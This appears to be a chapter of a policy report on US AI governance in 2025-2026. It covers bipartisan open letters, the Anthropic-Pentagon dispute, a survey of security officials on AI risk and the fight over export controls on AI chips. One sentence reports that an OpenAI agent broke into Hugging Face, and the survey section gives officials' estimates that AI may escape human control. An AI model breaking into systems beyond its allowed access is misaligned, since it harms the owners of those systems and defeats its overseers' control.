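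Organisers look for well-known people from each party because others will check the list before deciding whether to sign. The Center for AI Safety said one aim of its statement was to create "common knowledge", and the Future of Life Institute said the same of its *Statement on Superintelligence* two years later. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. Suppose 30 former officials privately want the government to test AI models, but each will say so only if at least ten others do. They may all stay silent, each waiting for the others. An organiser who gets conditional promises from 11 of them can publish the 11 names together, and the other 19 can then safely join.

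Timing matters most when Congress or an agency is about to decide something. In 2026 organisers sent a letter on autonomous weapons just before a House committee amended the defence bill. They timed a June letter on chip controls and a September 16 letter to Senate leaders the same way that year.

A signature shows that a person was willing to be publicly associated with a text on a particular day, but not why they agreed, which bill they would support, or how hard they would work to pass it. It is stronger evidence when the signer has something to lose. For example, a Trump ally who asks Trump to regulate AI companies could lose access to the White House, while a retired professor who signs the same request risks very little.

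| Appeal | Organisers or authors | Signatories | Main request | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | More than 71,000 people | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met | No US prohibition |
| Letter on Anthropic, early 2026 | Former officials and policy specialists | More than two dozen people | Laws on AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons | Several bills; an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation |
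| Newspaper article, May 4, 2026 | Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan | The two authors | Tighter chip controls and mandatory audits | No federal audit law |
| Letter to the White House, May 2026 | Humans First | More than 60 Trump allies | Mandatory tests and government approval before release | A voluntary review framework |
| Letter on autonomous weapons, 2026 | National security and AI specialists | Brad Carson, Brendan Steinhauser, Mark Beall and others | A human decision before any use of lethal force | A Senate committee approved a narrower rule on nuclear weapons |
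| Letter on the review framework, September 2026 | Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology | More than two dozen organisations | Publish the framework | The administration was still withholding it in early November |

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released a statement on October 22, 2025, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The political figures CyberScoop lists as signatories include Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff.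 According to a Future of Life Institute newsletter, seven former members of Congress from both parties also signed.

The same newsletter reported almost 65,000 signatures. The total had reached 71,390 by July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, so most people signed during the first wave of publicity. The total is a poor measure of American opinion because anyone in the world could sign, and several of the celebrities the organisers promoted are British or Irish.

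Signatories also read the text differently. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describing it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. But Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the same announcement that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. The blogger thezvi announced that he had signed in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a title that implies the prohibition is temporary. All three readings fit the text, which doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus or what would count as public support. A bill would have to settle both questions, and would probably lose the support of some signatories as a result.

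The institute published a national poll at the same time. Sixty-four per cent of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the existing lack of regulation. Tegmark concluded from the 5 per cent figure that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, since a person can want regulation and still want the United States to build superintelligence first, and the 64 per cent figure is better evidence of opposition to a race.

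Congress has not passed a prohibition. The institute had already organised a letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training, but Silicon Valley did not heed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). A prominent Trump supporter and a senior Obama official both signed the 2025 statement, a modest result that made it harder to dismiss the fear of superintelligence as one party's concern.

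### Requests for checks on powerful models

Dean Ball, who worked in Trump's White House, and Ben Buchanan, who worked in Biden's, made a more specific cross-party appeal in the New York Times on May 4, 2026. In the opening, which appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I.* (2026), they wrote that AI already posed immediate risks to national security and that Washington lacked urgency and a strong plan.

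AI Law Wiki (2026) lists their two main recommendations as tighter export controls on advanced AI chips and mandatory safety audits for frontier models. *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile commentary in The Dossier, quotes the audit proposal: "Congress should mandate audits of A.I. developers' safety claims and processes". Independent expert bodies would carry out the audits under government oversight. The quoted proposal does not include a power to stop a release if the auditors find a problem.

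The Dossier argues that the audits would protect large companies, because a start-up with seven engineers could not easily afford them. The auditors would also come from a small field in which most qualified people have worked for the big developers or for institutes those developers fund. The article disclosed that Buchanan was an outside adviser to Anthropic, and its main example of the danger was Anthropic's announcement that its Claude Mythos model had found thousands of critical flaws in widely used software.

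Congress could address the first objection by exempting small developers. The shortage of independent auditors would be harder to fix, and it affects any testing regime, including one run by the government. The claim that the article was a company memo is weaker, because Buchanan had worked on chip controls in government and his support for one of the two proposals was hardly new. Still, when two people have overlapping professional interests, their agreement is weaker evidence that the parties agree than it would be if they had little else in common.

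Two weeks later, more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, asked the White House to go further. The conservative group Humans First organised their letter. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reports that they supported mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before release. They compared such models to nuclear materials, which the government strictly controls, and to aircraft, which it certifies. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to give officials early access to their most advanced models, so the main new demands were that testing be mandatory and that the government be able to block a release.

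The Humans First letter may have been more useful to a bipartisan coalition than another letter with names from both sides, even though it was not itself bipartisan. Democrats could already point to members of their own party who favoured regulation, but to fewer prominent Trump supporters. The signatories distrusted what they called "unelected elites" in the technology industry, whereas Ball and Buchanan started from a concern about the government's capacity. In Sabatier's terms, people with different deep core beliefs had reached a similar policy core belief, that companies should not be the only judges of their own models. They still disagreed on whether the remedy should be an auditor, which reports on a company, or a licensing authority, which can stop it.

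Trump's June 2026 order on AI led to a voluntary framework for reviewing certain powerful models before release. The order came within weeks of both appeals, but officials were reportedly already considering an order on vetting models when Ball and Buchanan published, so neither appeal can clearly be credited with it. The order also did not go as far as the proposals in either appeal.

That month the administration showed that it would use compulsion without an agreed procedure. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the company concluded that it could comply only by shutting them down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s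 Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Ball called the move "baffling". Rasser complains that the government has no trusted, standard way to assess a frontier model and no proportionate remedy when it finds a fault. The audits in the May article would have supplied part of the assessment, but not the remedy.

The administration showed the voluntary framework to a select group of companies in August but did not publish it. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations then wrote to the White House asking for its release. The signatories included the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute and the consumer groups Free Press and Public Citizen. They argued that secrecy would damage public trust and could entrench the largest developers, because smaller and open-source companies did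 not know what the reviewers wanted. They also asked the administration to involve Congress.

These groups could sign together because they did not have to decide how strict the framework should be. Groups that suspect it is too burdensome and groups that suspect it is too weak both need to read it. Their agreement is little evidence of whether they would support the same law. As of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Gold also reports that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the document under the Freedom of Information Act, the law EPIC had used against NSCAI. A lawsuit takes longer than a letter, but a judge can order the government to respond.

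### The Anthropic dispute and autonomous weapons

Anthropic's contract negotiations with the Pentagon broke down in early 2026. The company would not let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk and demanding that other government contractors stop doing business with it.

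More than two dozen former defence and intelligence officials, academics and technology specialists wrote to Congress in protest. Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon’s Tactics* lists the former CIA director Michael Hayden, the retired vice admiral Donald Arthur, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten among the signatories. They addressed the letter to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, which write the annual defence bill, and named the senior Republican and Democrat on each.

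The signatories wrote that supply-chain designations exist to keep out companies "beholden to Beijing or Moscow", so the Pentagon was misusing the power by applying it to an American firm. They warned that investors would avoid a market in which the government could blacklist a company over a contract dispute. They defended Anthropic's two restrictions as mainstream, citing the laws of armed conflict and the Fourth Amendment, and asked Congress for clear policies on both subjects.

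Gizmodo describes the signatories as coming from across the political spectrum, but service under a Republican president is weak evidence that a signatory has influence with Republicans now. Hayden ran the CIA under George W. Bush and publicly supported Biden in 2020. He could speak with authority about surveillance, but his signature was unlikely to persuade Trump or Hegseth.

Court rulings have affected the designation more than the letter did. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes two conflicting decisions. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's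 ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning applies as easily to an American company as to a Chinese one, so it undercuts the signatories' main legal point. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Congress took up the underlying questions more readily. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) describes three bills introduced within a few months of the dispute to write Anthropic's restrictions into law. Senators Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand, both Democrats, each sponsored one. Don Beyer and two House colleagues introduced the third, a bipartisan bill on human authority over autonomous weapons.

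A second letter focused on weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight* names the group's president, Carson, as a signatory, along with Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Beall of the AI Policy Network. They wrote days before the House Armed Services Committee amended the defence bill for fiscal 2027. They wanted the law to require a human operator to approve each target, with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Without that condition, an operator could satisfy the rule by clicking "yes" to every recommendation from the machine.

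The signatories presented their request as echoing Vice President J.D. Vance's statement the week before that humans must make decisions over life and death. That let Republicans on the committee support the clause without opposing the administration. The letter also avoided the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, in which those Republicans would have had to take a side.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that in July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. The senators thus acted where agreement was widest, and the language would not affect the drones and other conventional weapons that the letter was mainly about.

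These three signatories show that a few people may be behind several appeals. Carson's organisation also led the September letter on the review framework, and Carson criticised the Anthropic designation in comments to Gizmodo. Beall had endorsed the superintelligence statement. A congressional office that receives all these appeals has heard from many people but fewer independent organisers.

### A campaign among British legislators

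In the United Kingdom, the advocacy group ControlAI has asked sitting legislators to sign. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the two houses of Parliament had backed its call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. They included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister. ControlAI recruited many of them through individual briefings, which take longer than emailing a text but let legislators ask questions before they commit.

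A sitting member's signature matters more than a former official's because the member can vote on a bill and question ministers. But British governments control most of Parliament's time and usually have a majority, so a cross-party list of signatories has little direct effect unless ministers act. In 2024 the Labour government promised legislation on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced it by the end of 2025. A group of 100 sitting members of Congress from both parties would have more power to act on their own, but none of the American appeals gathered nearly that many.

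### The 2026 survey of national security practitioners

People who would not sign a letter may still answer a confidential questionnaire. On September 2, 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, published a survey of 111 current and former officials, military officers and outside specialists. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the superintelligence statement, supported the project. Two of the survey's four authors work for IST and two for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how experts make predictions.

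Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collected the answers between April 30 and July 15. They invited 350 people, found through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 to those who finished. Sixteen of the 111 respondents answered in an interview and the rest online. The survey had more than 70 questions, some only for specialists in cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, or chemical and biological weapons.

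Eighty-seven per cent of the respondents had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Of those, 47 per cent had served in the Defense Department, 36 per cent in the State Department, 33 per cent in the White House and its offices, and 17 per cent in Congress. Retired generals and former under secretaries were among the respondents. The reported results do not include their party affiliation or which presidents they had served.

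The median respondent gave a 33 per cent probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, and 87 per cent of respondents gave a probability of 10 per cent or higher. Answers varied widely, with a quarter of respondents at 15 per cent or below and a quarter at 75 per cent or above. Respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, which the median respondent expected in 2032.

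The respondents were less pessimistic about mass casualties. About a quarter saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Asked for the highest risk of catastrophe society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI, 35 per cent of respondents chose a limit below 1 per cent, 12 per cent chose 20 per cent or more, and 24 per cent were too uncertain to choose.

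The survey then compared each person's estimate of the risk with that person's limit. Only 56 people had given a concrete answer to both questions. Of these, 45 per cent put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16 per cent (nine people) in the same range and 39 per cent in a lower one. The survey's most prominent figure, that 61 per cent (34 people) placed the risk at or above what they found acceptable, combines the first two groups. But the nine people whose answers were in the same range could have estimated the risk to be slightly below their limit. Only 25 people, fewer than half of the 56, clearly judged the risk to be higher than they would accept.

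Asked an open question about what the national security community fails to understand about AI, many respondents said that agencies lacked the expertise to assess AI products. One described an "expertise [and] capability dependence on industry voices", and others worried that companies would use the gap to shape policy for profit. Because the question was open, there is no percentage for this concern, and Cybersecurity Dive attributed it to the experts surveyed without saying how many had raised it. The answers show that experienced officials see the problem, but not how common the view is. They are consistent with the responses to a separate question, in which about three-quarters rated testing and evaluation as an effective way to reduce catastrophic risk.

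### What the survey can show

IST's publicity made several results sound stronger or simpler than they were. The press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), and the remarks in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) differ from the full results as follows.

| Public summary | Full results |
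|---|---|
| Press release: 33 per cent expected AI to escape human control within ten years | The median respondent gave this a 33 per cent probability |
| Launch event: respondents were "very confident" that it would happen | At least half put the probability at 33 per cent or lower |
| Press release: 61 per cent placed the risk of catastrophe at or above their limit | 34 of the 56 people who answered both questions |
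| Press release: 93 per cent favoured mandatory rules on AI cyber risks | 39 of 42 cybersecurity respondents chose some kind of standard; 11 chose mandatory federal rules across all sectors |
| Launch event: 70 per cent said AI already raises the risk of biological weapons | 33 per cent said it already does, and 37 per cent that it will within two or three years |

The way IST recruited respondents is a bigger problem. People who follow AI are more likely to know staff at an institute that works on AI risk, to accept its invitation, and to suggest colleagues who share their interest. In the final sample, 93 per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overrepresent people who consider AI an important issue. In the foreword, IST's chief executive and a retired general present the sample size as a protection against bias, but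 a larger sample reduces only random error, not bias from the way respondents were recruited.

Even a random sample of 56 people would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points around the 61 per cent figure, so the true share could be below half. Non-response adds further uncertainty. If all 111 respondents answered the question about losing control, about 97 of them put the probability at 10 per cent or higher. If the 239 people who were invited but did not finish were half as likely as respondents to hold that view, the share among all 350 would be about 57 per cent, compared with 87 per cent among respondents. Nobody knows how many of the 239 hold it, and the 350 were not a random selection of officials.

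The survey is more convincing where its results go against its likely bias, since a group recruited this way would probably lean heavily towards safety. In fact, 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed of development, a difference of about three people, while 38 per cent wanted a balance between the two. If even this sample was so divided, former officials as a whole are unlikely to be united behind slowing AI down.

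The answers also show how widely respondents shared the views in the letters. Ninety-six per cent said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, which is close to the clause that the Senate committee approved. Only 56 per cent supported a firm prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons that act without human authorisation, and 52 per cent supported one on AI in mass surveillance. The officials who defended Anthropic were right that its restrictions were not fringe positions. But far fewer respondents supported them than supported human control of nuclear weapons, and the letters were not evidence of a consensus.

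The survey closed on July 15, six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, so the answers may understate how worried respondents later became.

The survey's published results omit respondents' party and the administration they served in, so they cannot show whether Republicans and Democrats answered differently. A better survey could invite a random sample from a complete list, such as everyone who has held a Senate-confirmed national security post since 2009. If it also recorded which president appointed each person, Congress could see whether Trump's and Biden's former officials agree as widely as the joint letters suggest.

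## Export controls on AI chips across three administrations

Most Republicans and Democrats in Congress agree that China should not have the best American computing technology. That agreement was fairly easy to maintain until 2025, because Trump in his first term and then Biden both tightened export controls, and Congress mostly just had to approve. It became harder to maintain in Trump's second term, when he began to allow AI chip sales that members of his own party wanted to stop.

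### What the rules cover and how a licence works

AI developers need advanced chips both to train models and to run them. Training uses thousands of chips for weeks or months to set a model's parameters. Running the finished model, called inference, requires chips every time someone uses it. A company that is short of chips will train fewer models and serve fewer users, even if it has excellent researchers. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Washington can restrict the supply because American companies design the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies make the machines that chip factories need.

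The legal authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed as part of the same 2018 defence act that created NSCAI. Congress left the details to the executive branch, where the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need a licence and for which countries. BIS can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, so that sellers need a licence to supply it.

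An exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a license, naming the product, quantity, buyer and intended use. Officials from several departments review the application under a published policy, and BIS can approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. Under a "presumption of denial" they nearly always refuse, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application. A president can therefore open or close a market by changing that policy, without changing the list of controlled goods.

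BIS rates chips partly by "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H20 performs about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 2,368 (148 × 16). The H200 performs about 990 trillion and scores roughly 15,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score more than twice as high as the H200.

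### From Huawei to the diffusion rule

The first Trump administration aimed its controls at particular Chinese companies. It put the telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and a year later extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools. In December 2020 it added SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, to the list. It also persuaded the Dutch government not to let ASML sell China its most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

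Congress supported these steps, but it had already seen Trump bargain with export controls. In 2018 he lifted a ban on sales to ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, after talking to Xi Jinping. Senators of both parties restored the ban in their version of the defence bill, but negotiators removed the provision to satisfy the White House.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to all of China. The rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections but nearly the same computing power. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test and added a measure of performance per square millimetre of chip. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 32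 points below the new threshold of 2,400 for chips of its density.

The Biden administration's last major chip rule, the diffusion rule of January 2025, extended controls well beyond China. It let a small group of close allies buy nearly as many chips as they wanted and set limits for most other countries. It also required licences to export the parameters of the most powerful closed models. Nvidia campaigned against the rule, and Republican critics warned that countries facing a limit would turn to Huawei. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The earlier controls on China stayed in force. Bipartisan support for denying chips to China had not committed Republicans to limiting sales to countries such as India and Poland.

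### Trump's decisions on the H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed itself in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump went further and approved sales of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip, this time with 25 per cent going to the Treasury. Khawam points out that earlier administrations had refused to negotiate over national security controls, whereas this one treated them as part of trade policy.

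BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026, moving the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters had to certify that their Chinese customers had checks to keep the chips from the military. Shipments of each chip could not exceed half of its American sales. Khawam gives an estimate that the limit would still let China acquire nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips in one year, about twice what its own factories were expected to produce in 2026.

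The Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million. Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000, and both are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have links to the Chinese military. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

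Far fewer chips arrived than the US had approved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that Kessler told the House committee in July that the number shipped was "trivial". Beijing was also holding back imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

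Sales then rose briefly. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation chips to China in its latest quarter, then stopped shipping them and left Chinese data centres out of its next forecast. At a rough guess of $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

In early December 2026, American companies could still get licences to sell the H200 to China, but Nvidia was not using them. Blackwell chips remained off limits. The Commerce Department had also tightened the controls on November 16 with a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

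### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the main argument for looser controls, which is that Washington keeps some leverage over Chinese developers if they build on American chips. Cutting them off would give Huawei and its Chinese competitors a protected market and the money to improve, while American chipmakers would lose revenue they could spend on research. The argument also applies to other countries, which may adopt Chinese systems if American ones are hard to buy.

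Supporters of strict controls reply that China is short of chips now and will try to replace American ones whatever Washington does. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, calls the shortage the main thing preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI. Alibaba's leading AI scientist seemed to agree in January 2026, when he gave Chinese companies at most a 20 per cent chance of producing the world's top AI company within five years. Khawam also quotes Wei Shaojun, of China's semiconductor industry association, who said that even with Nvidia chips "our determination to pursue independent innovation will remain unwavering".

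Events in 2025 and 2026 count against Sacks's prediction. After Washington allowed sales of the H20, Beijing told companies not to buy it. Beijing later let in a limited number of H200s, which Washington had also allowed, and reportedly made buyers take domestic chips as well. James concludes that Chinese chips had taken over the home market by August. Selling did not keep China dependent on American chips, at least on these terms. However, Sacks could answer that years of controls had already convinced Chinese leaders that American supply was unreliable, and that relaxing the controls in 2025 came too late. Because shipments have been small, critics also cannot yet point to a Chinese advance that the H200 decision made possible.

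The revenue argument depends on whether Nvidia has chips to spare. While customers elsewhere are waiting for chips, Nvidia can sell them the ones it does not sell to China, so it loses little revenue. It would lose much more if production caught up with demand. Commercial interests are just as clear among supporters of the controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling these chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and his company competes with the Chinese developers who would buy them.

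Both policies are hard to enforce. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security doubt that anyone can verify the customer checks in the January rule, because a buyer can move chips once they are inside China. Chips also get past strict controls. In August, three conservative groups cited reports that a Chinese developer had trained its Kimi K3 model on Blackwell chips, at least partly in China, where no one could legally sell them.

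### The GAIN AI Act

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the first serious attempt to limit Trump's discretion. Their GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* quotes supporters presenting it as an "American first" measure and a help to small businesses waiting for chips. Republicans could therefore vote for it without saying the president was wrong about China.

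The Senate included the act in its version of the fiscal 2026 defence bill, which it passed by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025. Because that vote was on the whole bill, it is weak evidence of support for the chip clause alone. Sacks was already asking senators to remove the clause, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). Nvidia also lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final defence bill that December, as Trump was approving H200 sales.

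The Chip Security Act did not get into that year's defence act either. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, had introduced it in the Senate in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, led the House version with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. The bill would require a way to verify the location of exported chips, so that officials could detect smuggling. The final defence act did restrict American investment in Chinese AI and semiconductor companies, which the White House did not oppose.

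### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. He modeled it on the law on foreign arms sales. According to Khawam, the January 2026 version divides advanced chips into two groups.

The Commerce Department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice before approving sales of chips such as the H200 to a country of concern, and Congress could then block the sale by joint resolution. The department would have to refuse sales of more powerful chips, including the best Blackwells. It would also have to refuse sales of certain chips released after January 1, 2026, even if they fell below the higher threshold, so that Nvidia could not repeat what it had done with the H20. This version would also have cancelled existing licences for China.

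The bill reflects part of Sacks's argument in its treatment of allies. It would let approved American cloud companies send chips to most other countries without the usual licences, as long as the companies kept ownership and control of the chips. Mast could therefore say he was promoting American technology abroad as well as denying it to China.

The committee approved the bill on January 21 by 42 votes to 2. Democrats, including the committee's senior member, Gregory Meeks, backed it after members added a two-year ban on Blackwell sales, according to Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026). Republicans Rich McCormick of Georgia and Andy Barr of Kentucky voted no, and a third Republican, Darrell Issa of California, voted present, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

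In the days before the vote, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill online. Their posts shared phrases, and two had the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI". Several of the accounts had links to a public relations firm that had previously run undisclosed paid campaigns. Mast blamed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his "paid minions". Nobody has shown who paid for the posts, if anyone did, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. Sacks openly agreed with a post that called the bill an attack on the president's authority. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, told the committee that the bill would carry out Trump's own plan.

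The bill's review procedure is weaker than the comparison with arms sales suggests. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under the older law, but none has stopped a sale, because the president can veto the resolution. Khawam argues that Congress has most of its influence earlier, when the State Department informally consults committee leaders and usually waits if one of them objects. BIS has no such practice, so if it gave Congress only the formal 30 days, members would have to override a veto to stop a sale the president wanted.

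### The FDD Action letter of June 2026

FDD Action is the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which also runs the successor to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. On June 17, 2026, it organised a letter, *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), asking the four party leaders in Congress to put five measures into the next defence bill. The signatories wrote that America's lead in chips was "real but fragile" and that officials had weakened the controls over the past year. They did not name Trump in that criticism, and they credited both his first administration and Biden's with limiting Chinese AI companies.

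Most of the letter's 22 signatories belong to conservative or hawkish organisations. Five work for FDD Action or its parent foundation, three for the Hudson Institute and two for the Foundation for American Innovation, while others came from the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute. The letter was only marginally bipartisan. Chris McGuire worked in Biden's White House, and Eric Gastfriend is executive director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president is a former Democratic congressman. Mark Montgomery of the Solarium commission and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI also signed.

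A mostly conservative list probably suited the purpose, because Democrats in Congress already supported the bills and the leaders who had to be persuaded were Republicans.

| Request | Bill | Position on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Let Congress review sales of advanced chips, as it does arms sales | AI OVERWATCH Act | In the House's final defence text, with an 18-month ban on Blackwell-class sales |
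| Stop Chinese companies from using American chips through the cloud | Remote Access Security Act | Commerce issued a rule in November; the AI OVERWATCH provisions also address it |
| Verify where exported chips are | Chip Security Act | In the House's final defence text |
| Bring allies' controls on chipmaking machines into line with American ones | MATCH Act | In the House's final defence text, with softer rules on servicing |
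| Punish distillation attacks | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Not one of the three export-control bills in the House text |

In a distillation attack, someone sends a model huge numbers of queries and trains a copy on the answers. Chip controls do not prevent this, so the fifth request concerned a separate problem.

The letter's effect is hard to measure. Less than a month after its publication, senators put three of the five measures into a package of amendments to their defence bill, according to Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). But legislators had already been pushing the bills for months, according to the same item, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved all three before anyone signed the letter. At most, the signatories helped the bills' supporters argue that the measures belonged in the defence bill.

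### How the bills reached the final defence text

The defence bill that was supposed to include the chip measures was at risk that summer. Senate Democrats voted in July against opening debate on it because of its cost and the war in Iran. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its own version by only 216 votes to 212. Banks and Warren were still working together on the chip measures while their parties fought over the bill.

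In August, the Foundation for American Innovation, American Compass and Heritage Action wrote to House Republican leaders Mike Johnson and Steve Scalise. Their letter, *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), cited the committee votes: 42 to 2 for AI OVERWATCH, 42 to 0 for the Chip Security Act and 36 to 8 for the MATCH Act. In September, Nvidia and AMD were asking the administration to remove or soften the provisions, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026).

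Negotiators softened some of the restrictions, shortening the ban on Blackwell sales from two years to 18 months. The MATCH Act would still restrict Chinese access to chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, but it would let companies service restricted machines in China with American permission instead of banning this outright. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their rules.

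The negotiators needed approval from one last legislator, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, because he chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott gave his approval on December 3, shortly before opening a televised hearing with Huang.

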